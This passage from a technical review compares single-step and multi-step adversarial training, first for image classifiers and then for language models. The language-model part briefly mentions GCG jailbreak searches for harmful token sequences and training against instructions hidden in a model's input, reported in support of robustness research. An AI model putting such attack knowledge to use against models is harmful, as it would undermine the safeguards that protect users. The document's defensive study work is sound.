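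Li and colleagues did not run AutoAttack on the final networks, so the small lead over PGD training is less certain than the reduction in training time. They did test a network just after it recovered from catastrophic overfitting. Its accuracy was 40.22% under PGD-10 and 38.68% under FAB, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, so the recovery had restored real robustness.

### Rotating between attacks

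*Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2021) rotates through epochs of mixup (clean images blended in pairs), RS-FGSM and K-step PGD. These take 1, 2 and K + 1 forward and backward passes per batch respectively, so the average is two passes with K = 2, the same as for FGSM, and three with K = 5, the same as for PGD-2. A variant also averages three passes, using two PGD steps in the first third of training, five in the second and eight in the last.

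At 8/255, with a 60-epoch cyclic schedule, they measured these accuracies under AutoAttack:

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Minutes, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM | 0.00% | 0.00% | 123 |
| Rotation, K = 2 | 41.36% | 20.34% | 123 |
| PGD-2 | 41.87% | 20.40% | 179 |
| Rotation, K = 5 | 43.71% | 21.69% | 182 |
| Rotation, K = 2, 5, 8 | 45.68% | 23.28% | 183 |
| PGD-7 | 46.88% | 23.40% | 464 |

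Using multi-step attacks in one epoch out of three was enough to produce a robust network by the end of training, in the same time as RS-FGSM. Raising K during training worked better than keeping it at 5. It also worked better than rotation with K fixed at 8, which takes more computation, so the weaker early attacks did no harm.

The comparison with PGD-2 is biased in the rotation's favor, because Wang, Song and colleagues ran PGD-2 with a random start and steps of half the radius, the weakest of the three versions that Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried. The rotation also benefited from mixup. Robustness was lower when Wang, Song and colleagues used ordinary clean images in the first stage, so part of the gain comes from augmentation rather than the order of the attacks.

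### How close is close enough

The results support a narrower version of Wong and colleagues' conclusion, that a weak attack can be enough as long as its examples have nearly the highest loss in the box, as FGSM's do before a collapse. A low loss on the training attack cannot show that this is still true, because the loss is low both when the network is robust and when its gradients mislead the attack.

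A weak attack is still less effective for training than a strong one, even when it avoids a collapse. The staged schedules suggest that most of the remaining gap between RS-FGSM and PGD training comes from the attack used near the end. But a stronger attack is not always better. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained with PGD could end up predicting one class for every image, even though the same networks learned well from clean images.

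Whether an attack is strong enough also depends on the threat model and the network. Multi-step attacks have failed as training attacks under L1 and L0 limits, so the number of steps alone does not guarantee that an attack is strong enough.

### Language models

Text consists of discrete tokens, so a gradient step cannot alter it directly. Researchers therefore often train language models on perturbed embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. A few have varied the number of attack steps.

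*Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2024) compared single-step and multi-step perturbations on 1,000 film reviews. The perturbations had the same direction in over 90% of embedding dimensions, and the paper concludes that multiple steps are redundant. The comparison used an ordinarily fine-tuned model and a PGD-trained one. The important test would be on a model trained with single steps, because in image classifiers FGSM and PGD also agree well until single-step training collapses.

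*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) trained the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma with one attack step per example. This reduced the success rate of GCG, an attack that searches for harmful token sequences, by 62.5 percentage points, which the paper describes as similar to the multi-step result. The same training without attacks reduced it by only 2.5 points, so the single step clearly helped. But the experiment tested the model only against GCG, which uses gradients to choose tokens, so gradient masking could make the model look safer than it is.

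More steps did help in *SecPO* (2026), which trains models to ignore instructions that an attacker has hidden in their input. *SecPO* gave Llama-3.1-8B ten adjustable embeddings per example and optimised them for five or ten steps before each update. Attack success was lower with ten steps in all three positions tested. But at the same learning rate, ten steps can also move the embeddings further than five, so the benefit may come from larger perturbations rather than a more accurate search.

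None of these comparisons tests for catastrophic overfitting. Testing for it would require attacking a model repeatedly during single-step training, with both a multi-step embedding attack and a gradient-free attack. For training that perturbs activations deeper in the model, no one seems to have tested even the effect of the number of attack steps.
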